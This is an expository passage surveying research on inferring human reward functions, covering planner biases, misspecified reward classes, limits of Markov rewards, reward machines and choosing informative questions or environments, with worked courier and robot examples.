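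In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a person walks through a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. A naive agent who prefers the café takes the shortest route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid temptation. Their program computes a joint posterior over how much the agent likes each place, what she believes, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. In one test, the agent ate donuts on two occasions out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour made sense as a way of avoiding temptation.

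Joint inference doesn't always give a single answer. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, she may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, so the posterior keeps both possibilities.

Nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary pedestrian, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges, reasoning that people are good at inferring preferences in familiar settings. When 120 people saw routes like these, after earlier trips that suggested the pedestrian liked the café, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. In the test with two donut trips out of three, 27 of 50 people thought she preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be much support.

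The theorem still holds, but this approach avoids it by limiting which planners the observer considers. The family includes no planners for people who are indifferent to reward or who seek out what they dislike, so those explanations never receive any probability. The researchers chose the family and checked the results against human intuition, which Armstrong and Mindermann think is the source of normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard for checking results as a priority for future work. If the family leaves out a person's real bias, the observer is again using a wrong model.

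### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a demonstrator's biases instead of listing them in advance. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its structure resembles a standard planning calculation. Training the network on behaviour whose rewards are known teaches it how the demonstrator plans. The researchers can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

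The method adds assumptions to get around the theorem. Both versions assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. One version also assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's reward on some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the reward on the others. The other version instead assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains a network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts this learned planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

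The tests used random 14-by-14 grids and 12 simulated demonstrators. Six chose without noise: an optimal planner, two hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. Its score is the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning with the reward it inferred.

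| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact planning calculation, near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
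| Planner learned with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the network and the inferred rewards together predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the other methods did. For the optimal demonstrator, they predicted 72% of actions correctly on new grids with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the method with a near-optimal start. Yet the inferred rewards were almost useless for planning, so someone who chose the method with the best predictions would have chosen the one with the worst rewards.

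Learning the planner did best on average, but its advantage came from the noisy demonstrators, and it did no better than assuming optimality for those without noise. The benefit was clearest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards scored about 99%, compared with 75 to 77% for the Boltzmann assumption. Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this for the demonstrators without noise, where an exact calculation scored nine points higher than either learned planner. The exact calculation did far worse for the noisy demonstrators because it assumed too little noise.

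Neither version contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann. Known rewards must come from a source other than behaviour, such as a game with an agreed score. The demonstrator must also plan the same way when the reward is unknown, and Shah and colleagues concede that people may have different biases on different kinds of task. The near-optimal start rules out the reversed explanation by assumption. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results don't show how close to optimal real people are, or how similar their biases are from one task to the next.

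### When the reward is known and the beliefs are not

Econometricians face a similar trade-off between rewards and beliefs. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, and then infer the rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer who knows the reward can instead infer beliefs.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that a professional tennis player who is serving wants only to win the service game. They found that many servers, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, could have won more often by choosing different serve directions (to the receiver's left, right or body). By their estimate, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would have risen from 71% to 91.5%, at least until Djokovic noticed the change. An observer who assumed that Nadal knew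 the odds and planned perfectly would have to conclude that he cared about something besides winning.

Anderson and colleagues instead attribute the lost games mainly to wrong beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses. But the beliefs they infer depend on the planner they assume. They fitted three planners to ten pairings of server and receiver. One plans only the current serve, one the current point, and one the whole service game. When Nadal served to Federer, he won 79% of his service games. His choices implied beliefs under which he would win only 64% if he planned the whole game, but 81% if he planned one point at a time. The point-by-point planner fitted best in four pairings, the serve-by-serve planner in three and the whole-game planner in one, while a model with no planner fitted best in the other two.

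The researchers could compare these explanations because they had the results of the serves as well as the choices, and fitted one set of probabilities to both. This favours planners that make the players' beliefs look realistic. But a far-sighted server who really was that pessimistic would choose the same directions, so the comparison relies on assuming that professionals aren't too badly wrong about their own game.

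Even with the reward fixed, the observer must therefore still separate the agent's beliefs from its planning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a related ambiguity, in which behaviour only partly determines an agent's internal model of the world, and works out which actions remain possible in new situations. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead takes a person's beliefs as known and calculates how much ambiguity remains about her values.

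Experiments can help if the observer knows what kind of bias to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a user who learns from experience which of several options is best, but whose confirmation bias makes her give bad experiences less weight. She may settle permanently on a worse option, in which case watching her for longer doesn't reveal her real preference. The paper proves that a block of trials in which every option gives zero reward makes the preference identifiable again. The proof assumes a particular form of confirmation bias, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that behaves differently during the experiment.

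## What if no reward function considered matches the true objective?

Bayesian inference only compares candidate rewards with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the courier's true objective makes each of her choices 90% likely, but the observer has considered only two other rewards, which make each choice 50% and 40% likely. Starting from even odds, the observer will favour the first by about 800 to 1 after 30 choices. The observer never calculates that the true objective makes those choices about 45 million times more likely than the first candidate does.

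The true objective may be missing because the features leave something out, such as a dog in the park. It may also depend on something an ordinary reward function can't represent, such as what the courier did ten minutes ago.

### When the features can't express the objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that sees each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. If the reward must be a weighted sum of these three numbers, probably no set of weights comes close to the true reward.

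Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which a screen makes by combining red and green. The target's reward then has to equal the reward of grass plus the reward of lava.

| Terrain | Red | Green | True reward | Reward under weights that fit grass and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | −10 | +1.2 |

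If the target is good and grass is bad, lava has to be even better than the target. Clearer evidence for the first two from the training behaviour therefore makes the robot more confident that it should enter lava. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because every reward that fits the training behaviour ranks lava above the target. With 50 numbers per cell, the Lavaland robot had enough spare weights to remain uncertain about lava.

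Adding a feature for the product of red and green would solve the problem, because the target could then have its own value and training would no longer determine the value of lava. The robot would be uncertain about lava again, so a cautious planner would go around it. The larger class of rewards includes the true one, but the same evidence leaves more uncertainty about which one it is.

A designer can keep adding features, but may never add enough for a very capable agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure in bits how much information the agent's reward contains about the true one. For example, answers to a fixed list of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, can supply at most 1,000 bits. They consider environments where acting at random is fairly safe but competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is disastrous. They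 argue that in these environments, a fixed reward for outcomes would need a prohibitive amount of information to be safe for a sufficiently capable agent, whether the designer writes the reward or the agent learns it from data. How far this applies in practice depends on whether real environments meet those conditions.

### Noticing that no candidate fits

A robot can sometimes detect that none of its candidate rewards explains what a person is doing. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people who push it. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so a robot using an ordinary learning method infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

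Bobu and colleagues compare her push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If a much smaller push would have been enough, she was probably trying to change something else. The comparison gives an estimate of the rationality parameter:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of her push, ‖u\*‖² is the squared strength of the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary.

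For example, suppose a push has only a sideways and a downward part, so k = 2. She pushes sideways with a strength of 4 and down with a strength of 3, so ‖u‖² = 25. Pushing straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with ‖u\*‖² = 9, so β̂ is about 0.06. If the sideways part had been only 0.5, β̂ would have been 4.

The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the push was about a feature it knows, and learns less from the push when that probability is low. To calibrate this step, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature, then ran the method with and without that feature. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew the feature.

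The researchers then tested the method while the robot was learning, again with 12 people. When people corrected something outside the robot's features, its movements stayed significantly closer to what they wanted than those of a robot that learned from every push. The difference was not significant when they corrected a known feature. People also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because the method helps the robot decide when to ignore a push, but not work out what the push meant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the approach to demonstrations and acknowledges the same limitation.

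A low β̂ can also mean that the person is clumsy, but it still makes sense for the robot to learn little in that case. A bigger problem arises when a push meant for something else happens to be efficient for an objective the robot does consider. If the person pushes the arm straight down to keep it away from a lamp, and the robot has no feature for lamps, the push looks like a perfect way to lower the cup, and the robot confidently infers that she wants the cup lower.

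### A task that no Markov reward can express

Better features don't help if the reward function has the wrong form. The reward functions in an MDP are Markov, which means that they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks such a reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a reward-maximising agent called Bob. She can define the task in three ways:

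- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also be incomplete.

For each kind of definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each. Suppose the courier passes two noticeboards on her walk and has to put up a notice on exactly one. The state records only which board she is at. Let p₁ and s₁ be the discounted rewards for posting and skipping at the first board, and p₂ and s₂ those at the second.

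| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Post, then skip | Yes | p₁ + s₂ |
| Skip, then post | Yes | s₁ + p₂ |
| Post twice | No | p₁ + p₂ |
| Skip twice | No | s₁ + s₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to p₁ + s₁ + p₂ + s₂, and so do the returns of the other two. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the others.

An observer who assumes a Markov reward will misunderstand this courier. Suppose she tosses a coin each morning to choose the board. He sees her post half the time at each board, so he infers a reward that makes her indifferent between posting and skipping. That reward fits her behaviour at each board perfectly, but it predicts that on half of all mornings she will post either no notices or two, which she never does. He can find the mistake only by looking at whole walks.

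Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies and every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action.
2. For each policy on the list, calculate the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
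3. Use linear programming to look for rewards that make all the acceptable policies equally good and better than the others on the list by the largest possible margin.

If the margin is positive, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the noticeboard task, posting twice and skipping twice would both have to fall short by the margin, but the sums are equal, so the margin can't be positive.

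The algorithm runs in polynomial time for any finite environment, provided the rewards can take any value. It can also search for a single reward that works in several environments. Some tasks have a suitable reward for each individual environment but none that works in all of them, so a reward that is perfect in one environment may not work in another.

Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks even among sets of acceptable policies chosen at random. Their environments were small, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

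### Trade-offs, risk and what is possible

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that doesn't depend on the past is optimal under some Markov reward. They use a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They identify three classes of task for which Markov rewards usually can't meet this standard.

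A multi-objective task combines several rewards by some rule. Suppose the courier can visit a northern or a southern district, and her visit is worth 10 to the district she chooses. She wants to maximise the lower of the two districts' average benefits. Tossing a coin gives each district 5 on average, so she prefers it to always going north or always going south. Under a single reward function, the coin toss is worth the average of the two trips, so it can't be better than both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a multi-objective task only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

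In a risk-sensitive task, the agent cares about more than the average return. Suppose the courier values the square root of her total earnings for the day, and must choose between a certain payment of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If she has earned nothing yet, she takes the 5, because √5 ≈ 2.24 is more than the gamble's average of 1.66. If she has already earned 100, the gamble is slightly better, averaging 10.27 against 10.25 for the certain payment. A Markov reward can't produce both choices unless the state records her earnings.

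Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by a constant. No Markov reward can therefore have a return that is the square root of another's. The proof includes trajectories that a particular environment rules out. The restriction disappears in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way and so determines the path that led to it.

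A modal task depends on what the agent could do, as well as what it does. The courier, for instance, might want to always be able to return to the station. In one town, a designer could list the places she can't return from and penalise them, but the list would be wrong as soon as a bridge closed. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all of them unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible. If the courier avoids a street because its gate locks behind her, an observer may infer that she dislikes the street and keep penalising it after someone removes the lock.

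Most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward, so Skalse and Abate conclude that these algorithms will be misspecified in many situations. But a task that no Markov reward can express exactly may still have one that is close enough for practical purposes. Skalse and Abate leave open how much value an agent could lose by using such an approximation.

### When is a single reward enough?

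Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a single Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences between histories and between gambles over histories, and start with four standard axioms of rational choice:

- Completeness: any two options can be compared.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
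- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these axioms can be represented by a utility for each history, and the better gamble is the one with the higher expected utility. The change in utility at each step could serve as a reward, but it might depend on everything that happened before. A fifth axiom rules this out. It requires that adding the same first step t to two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. The utility of a history then has the form

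u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

The noticeboard task violates the fifth axiom because posting at the second board is better than skipping it if the courier skipped the first, but worse if she posted there. Multiplying a difference by a number between 0 and 1 can't reverse it in this way. The preference for the square root of earnings violates the same axiom. Both problems disappear if the state also records whether a notice is up, in the first case, and how much she has earned, in the second. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same remedy for their own example of risk aversion.

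Adding memory to the state doesn't help a reward capture the courier's preference for a coin toss between the two districts, because that preference violates independence. The courier is indifferent between going north and going south, so by independence a coin toss between them should be no better than either. However much the state records, a single reward gives the coin toss the average of the two values. The theorem doesn't cover modal tasks, because Bowling and colleagues define goals by what happens and not by what the environment would have allowed.

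People often violate the standard axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are separate from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. An observer must therefore decide whether a violation is a mistake or part of what the person wants. An observer who assumes a single reward has to treat the courier's coin toss as indifference or error, even if she is trying to be fair.

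### Using several rewards

An observer who wants to allow for such preferences can use a vector of rewards, one for each objective. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that vectors of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Two rewards are enough for the noticeboard task. One gives +1 for each notice and the other gives −1, and a policy is acceptable if the expected totals are at least 1 and −1. However, this test can wrongly accept a random policy. A courier who tosses a separate coin at each board passes because she puts up one notice on average, even though half the time she puts up none or two.

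Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressiveness requires violating at least one axiom. Suppose the courier wants the highest average pay but only considers options with an average safety score of at least zero.

| Option | Average pay | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 |

She prefers A to B because B is too dangerous. But she prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C, which violates independence. This is strange for a single trip, but a company with an annual safety target might reason the same way.

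### What a richer class costs the observer

A richer class of rewards gives the observer more to infer from the same behaviour. In the town with 30 squares, the courier's policy already leaves one number free for each square. If every step has a second reward, the observer must find 240 numbers instead of 120, as well as the rule that combines the two rewards. If the state also records whether a notice is up, there are 60 states and 60 free numbers. If it records the courier's last ten steps, each square has up to about a million possible records. The observer may see more varied behaviour once he takes her history into account, but each extra state still adds a free number.

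A reward machine limits this growth by recording only the progress that matters for the task. *RM-VLM* (2026) describes it as a finite-state machine whose nodes summarise the history. Events such as putting up a notice move it from one node to another, and each move can give a reward. The reward becomes Markov once the state includes the current node. For the noticeboards, three nodes are enough: no notices, one notice and two notices.

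*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) infers reward machines from behaviour. The observer knows the environment, the event associated with each state and the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of events, but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different sequences, the machine must be in a different node each time. The algorithm collects these pairs of sequences and finds the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different nodes. It then uses ordinary IRL to infer the rewards.

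The result is guaranteed to produce the same behaviour as the true machine if the observer knows the policy for long enough sequences. A length equal to the number of states times the square of the maximum number of nodes is sufficient. For a robot that patrols four rooms on a 16-square grid, with a limit of four nodes, this is 256 events. In practice, sequences of up to six events were enough.

However, machines that produce the same behaviour can represent different goals. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden one. It keeps receiving a reward of 1 forever if it succeeds, but if it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 and then nothing more. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random and an observer can't tell success from failure.

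The true machine has four nodes. With a limit of four nodes, the algorithm found more than 1,000 machines that fitted the behaviour. With a limit of three, it found only one, ignoring node names. But that machine has to use the same node after success and failure, so it can't give a lasting reward for success alone. The answer is unique only because the three-node limit excludes the true machine.

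The ambiguity is greater still if the observer doesn't know which events matter. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the events as well as the reward machine. In a 16-square warehouse where a robot had to pick up and drop off goods, more than 150,000 candidates fitted its behaviour over histories of up to three steps. With histories of up to nine steps, 12 remained, and they differed only in their labels.

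The observer can narrow the candidates with less data by asking how the robot would act after particular histories. The method chooses pairs of histories that lead to the same node under about half the sampled candidates and to different nodes under the rest. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials found the true machine, up to renaming, by a depth of 12 steps. When pairs were chosen at random, the trials had made little progress even at 20 steps.

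These experiments assume that the observer knows the exact action probabilities after each history he considers. If he had to estimate them from a limited number of observations, the robot might seem to act differently after two histories purely by chance. An observer who treated every such difference as real would add nodes that the true machine doesn't have.

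## How much information do demonstrations and questions yield?

Shehab and colleagues found the warehouse robot's reward machine much sooner when they chose which histories to ask about than when they picked histories at random. A robot learning from its designer faces a similar choice. It could ask her for another reward function, ask which of two routes she prefers, or watch her walk through a new maze. To choose among these, it needs a common measure of how much it would learn from each.

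### Counting in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidate rewards

Here p is the probability of each candidate, and entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and one certain candidate has 0 bits. The information in an answer is how much it lowers the entropy.

The robot in the grass example starts with four equally likely candidates, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty, one about grass and one about lava. The designer's proxy raises the robot's belief that grass is worse than dirt to 88% and lowers its uncertainty to 1.53 bits. The proxy therefore yields 0.47 bits, all about grass.

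Now suppose the robot shows her the two routes at the new site, the short one across lava and the long one over seven dirt cells, and asks which she prefers. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks the short route 99.8% of the time if lava is harmless and 1.8% of the time if it is terrible. The robot doesn't know what she will answer, so it averages over the possibilities. The result is the expected information gain:

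expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer, which is almost exactly 1 bit. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes. This is about 0.08 bits, so the expected gain is 0.92 bits, nearly all of the robot's 1 bit of uncertainty about lava.

The second term stops the robot from asking uninformative questions. If two routes each cross four dirt cells, the designer is equally likely to choose either one, whatever she thinks of grass or lava. Both terms then equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

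A question with k possible answers yields at most log₂ k bits on average, because that is the highest entropy the answer can have. A comparison of two routes yields at most 1 bit, and a choice among five at most 2.3. A particular answer can also leave the robot less certain. If the designer compared the two training routes after writing her proxy and picked the one over grass, the robot's belief about grass would go back to 50%.

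### Treating all feedback as choices

The reward-rational choice framework of Jeon and colleagues lets a robot calculate the expected information gain from many kinds of feedback. Once the robot knows the options and the behaviour each one stands for, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each choice under each candidate reward.

| Feedback | Options | Corresponding behaviour |
|---|---|---|
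| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly by the push |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the agent does in training with that reward |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |
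| The state of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to that state |

The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet on the shortest path across a room is still pristine, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. The choice of feedback can be evidence too. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thought a correction wasn't enough.

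If the pieces of feedback are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy that works in two training environments still leaves candidates that behave badly in two others. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining candidate behaves correctly in all four.

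Jeon and colleagues also simulated a learner that could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. But they assumed that every answer was perfectly reliable. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are noisy, comparisons can yield more information than demonstrations, even when the same β applies to both.

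Suppose there are ten routes and two candidate rewards. Under one reward, only the first route is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, while under the other, only the second route is worth 1. With β = 1, a comparison of those two routes yields 0.16 bits and a demonstration yields 0.05, because the person usually takes one of the eight routes that don't help distinguish the rewards. With β = 10, both yield almost one bit. If there were ten candidate rewards, each favouring a different route, a demonstration from a careful person could yield up to 3.3 bits, but a comparison could still yield no more than 1.

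### Asking a designer to choose among reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Sören Mindermann and colleagues, replaces the designer's single proxy with a series of questions. For each question, the robot gives her a short list of reward functions and asks which one produces the best behaviour in the training environment. It then updates its belief with the usual IRD formula. The normalising term Z is now easy to compute because it covers only the reward functions on the list.

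A designer's choice from a short list can also reveal preferences that her favourite proxy can't. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose software buys her plane tickets. In training, she adjusts the reward until the software picks the best flight available, a nonstop one for $7. She never mentions that she dislikes flying overnight, because the software made no mistake that would have reminded her. The method then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but by choosing the second she reveals that she would pay extra to avoid a night flight.

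Comparing suboptimal behaviours can yield more information than asking only for the best one. Suppose five proxies lead to five different behaviours, and the designer never makes mistakes. Asking the designer for the best behaviour yields at most 2.3 bits, and asking again adds nothing. Comparing the behaviours in pairs can establish the whole order from best to worst. There are 120 possible orders, so the comparisons can yield up to 6.9 bits.

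The robot looks for the list with the highest expected gain. There are about 75 million ways to choose five proxies from a pool of 100, too many to check, so the method starts with a random proxy and repeatedly adds the one that increases the expected gain most. This takes only a few hundred calculations. The method can also work out in advance how the agent would behave under each proxy in the pool, so the designer doesn't have to wait while it plans.

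Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated designers in two settings. One was a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a ten-by-ten grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. They measured regret in environments the robot had not seen. On the first question, a longer list was better. But after as few as five questions, short lists led to lower regret than repeating ordinary IRD, even when the robot chose the lists at random. Choosing them by expected gain lowered regret further, and the step-by-step search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random lists.

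They also tried questions in which the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the robot fixes the rest. These questions can cover many reward functions without listing each one, and they worked well even with one adjustable feature. The true reward could be more complicated than the proxies. By asking only about weighted sums of features, the robot learned rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, because it used the behaviour each proxy produced as evidence and ignored the proxy's weights.

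The simulated designers answered exactly as the robot assumed, with the same β, so the results are probably better than real designers would produce. In the grass example, the method would not help with lava, because every list of proxies would yield zero bits about it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments.

### One reward function for each environment

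Designers who use several environments usually try to write one reward function that works in all of them. This can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, by Ellis Ratner and colleagues, lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines them:

P(R | all proxies) ∝ P(R) × P(proxy 1 | R, environment 1) × … × P(proxy N | R, environment N)

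The multiplication assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, which isn't true if the designer repeats the same mistake about grass. Even when the assumption holds, each additional proxy for a similar environment yields less information. A second proxy for an environment like the one in the grass example has an expected gain of 0.21 bits, less than half that of the first. If the second environment were the site with lava, and one proxy led to each route, the expected gain would be 0.92 bits.

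Ratner and colleagues compared separate proxies with a single joint one in two user studies. Thirty people designed rewards for gridworlds, and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated writing separate proxies 84.6% higher for ease of use. Some of the improvement in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference, so they also applied it to the joint proxies, and separate proxies still led to significantly less regret.

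In follow-up experiments with more varied gridworlds, the average advantage was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It largely disappeared when every environment contained all five types of terrain, because each proxy then had to balance all five at once. It also disappeared when each environment contained only two types, which made the task easy with either method. People took longer on environments where few reward functions produced the right path, but these environments led to lower regret, as we would expect if a harder task rules out more wrong rewards.

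In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take. A real designer also has to decide what the robot should do, so the time savings might differ in practice.

### Choosing where to watch someone

An observer who relies on demonstrations can also choose the environment in which the agent acts. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish the ambiguity about the reward that this choice can remove from the ambiguity that remains. They assume that the agent plans perfectly and that the reward depends only on the state.

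In Amin and Singh's setting, no experiment can reveal the reward's scale or a constant added to all of it, or rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. They call this ambiguity representational. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, and prove that an observer who can make any action lead to any state can remove it to any desired precision with surprisingly few environments.

Their algorithm first finds the best square through a knockout tournament. It pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay on its square or move to the other one in the pair, which shows which of the two is better. It then repeats this with the winners until one square is left. A similar tournament finds the worst square. On each remaining square, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst square. By adjusting the odds, the algorithm finds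 where each square lies between those two.

In the courier's town of 30 squares, five environments are enough to find the best square and five to find the worst. Seven more narrow the reward of each remaining square to within 1% of the range between the worst and best rewards. The number is small because the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. In the last stage, the observer learns the answer to a yes-or-no question about each of the 28 remaining squares from a single environment, which can therefore yield up to 28 bits.

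Nobody can rebuild a town that freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only pick from a fixed set of environments. They propose repeatedly choosing the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, however the agent responds. They prove that this needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan.

In one simulation, researchers tried to infer the rewards on a ten-by-ten grid by moving the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze had an error of more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 when an algorithm chose the walls and 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose them at random.

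All of this assumes that the agent wants the same things and plans perfectly in every environment. If the observer doesn't know how she plans, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, however many environments he tries.

An observer may also waste effort learning parts of the reward that make no difference. If the robot in the grass example will never work near grass again, it gains nothing by resolving the remaining 0.53 bits of uncertainty about grass. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments by regret instead of entropy. For each environment, their method finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under the observer's current beliefs. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this lowest expected regret is largest.

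At the site with lava, the robot can expect a reward of −6 at best, compared with −4 if it knew what lava was worth, so its expected regret is 2. Where a short dirt path avoids the lava, its expected regret is zero, because it would take the path whatever lava was worth. Expected regret is also zero in an impossible maze, because knowing the reward wouldn't help, so the method doesn't waste the expert's time on it.

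Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with mazes that contain three goals and some lava. In a fixed maze, the expert would always go to the nearest goal and never reveal the other two. By changing the maze, the method found all three goals and most of the lava after three demonstrations. In larger tests, including some with simulated robots, choosing the environments made learning more efficient and the learned rewards more robust to changes in the dynamics.

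### Finding the designer's blind spots

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply the same idea to people who write reward functions. Each time the designer writes a proxy reward, their method proposes a new environment with high expected information gain, and she revises the proxy. They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane among other vehicles and traffic cones, using a six-feature reward.

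With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. On average, the rewards they designed in environments chosen by the method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road.

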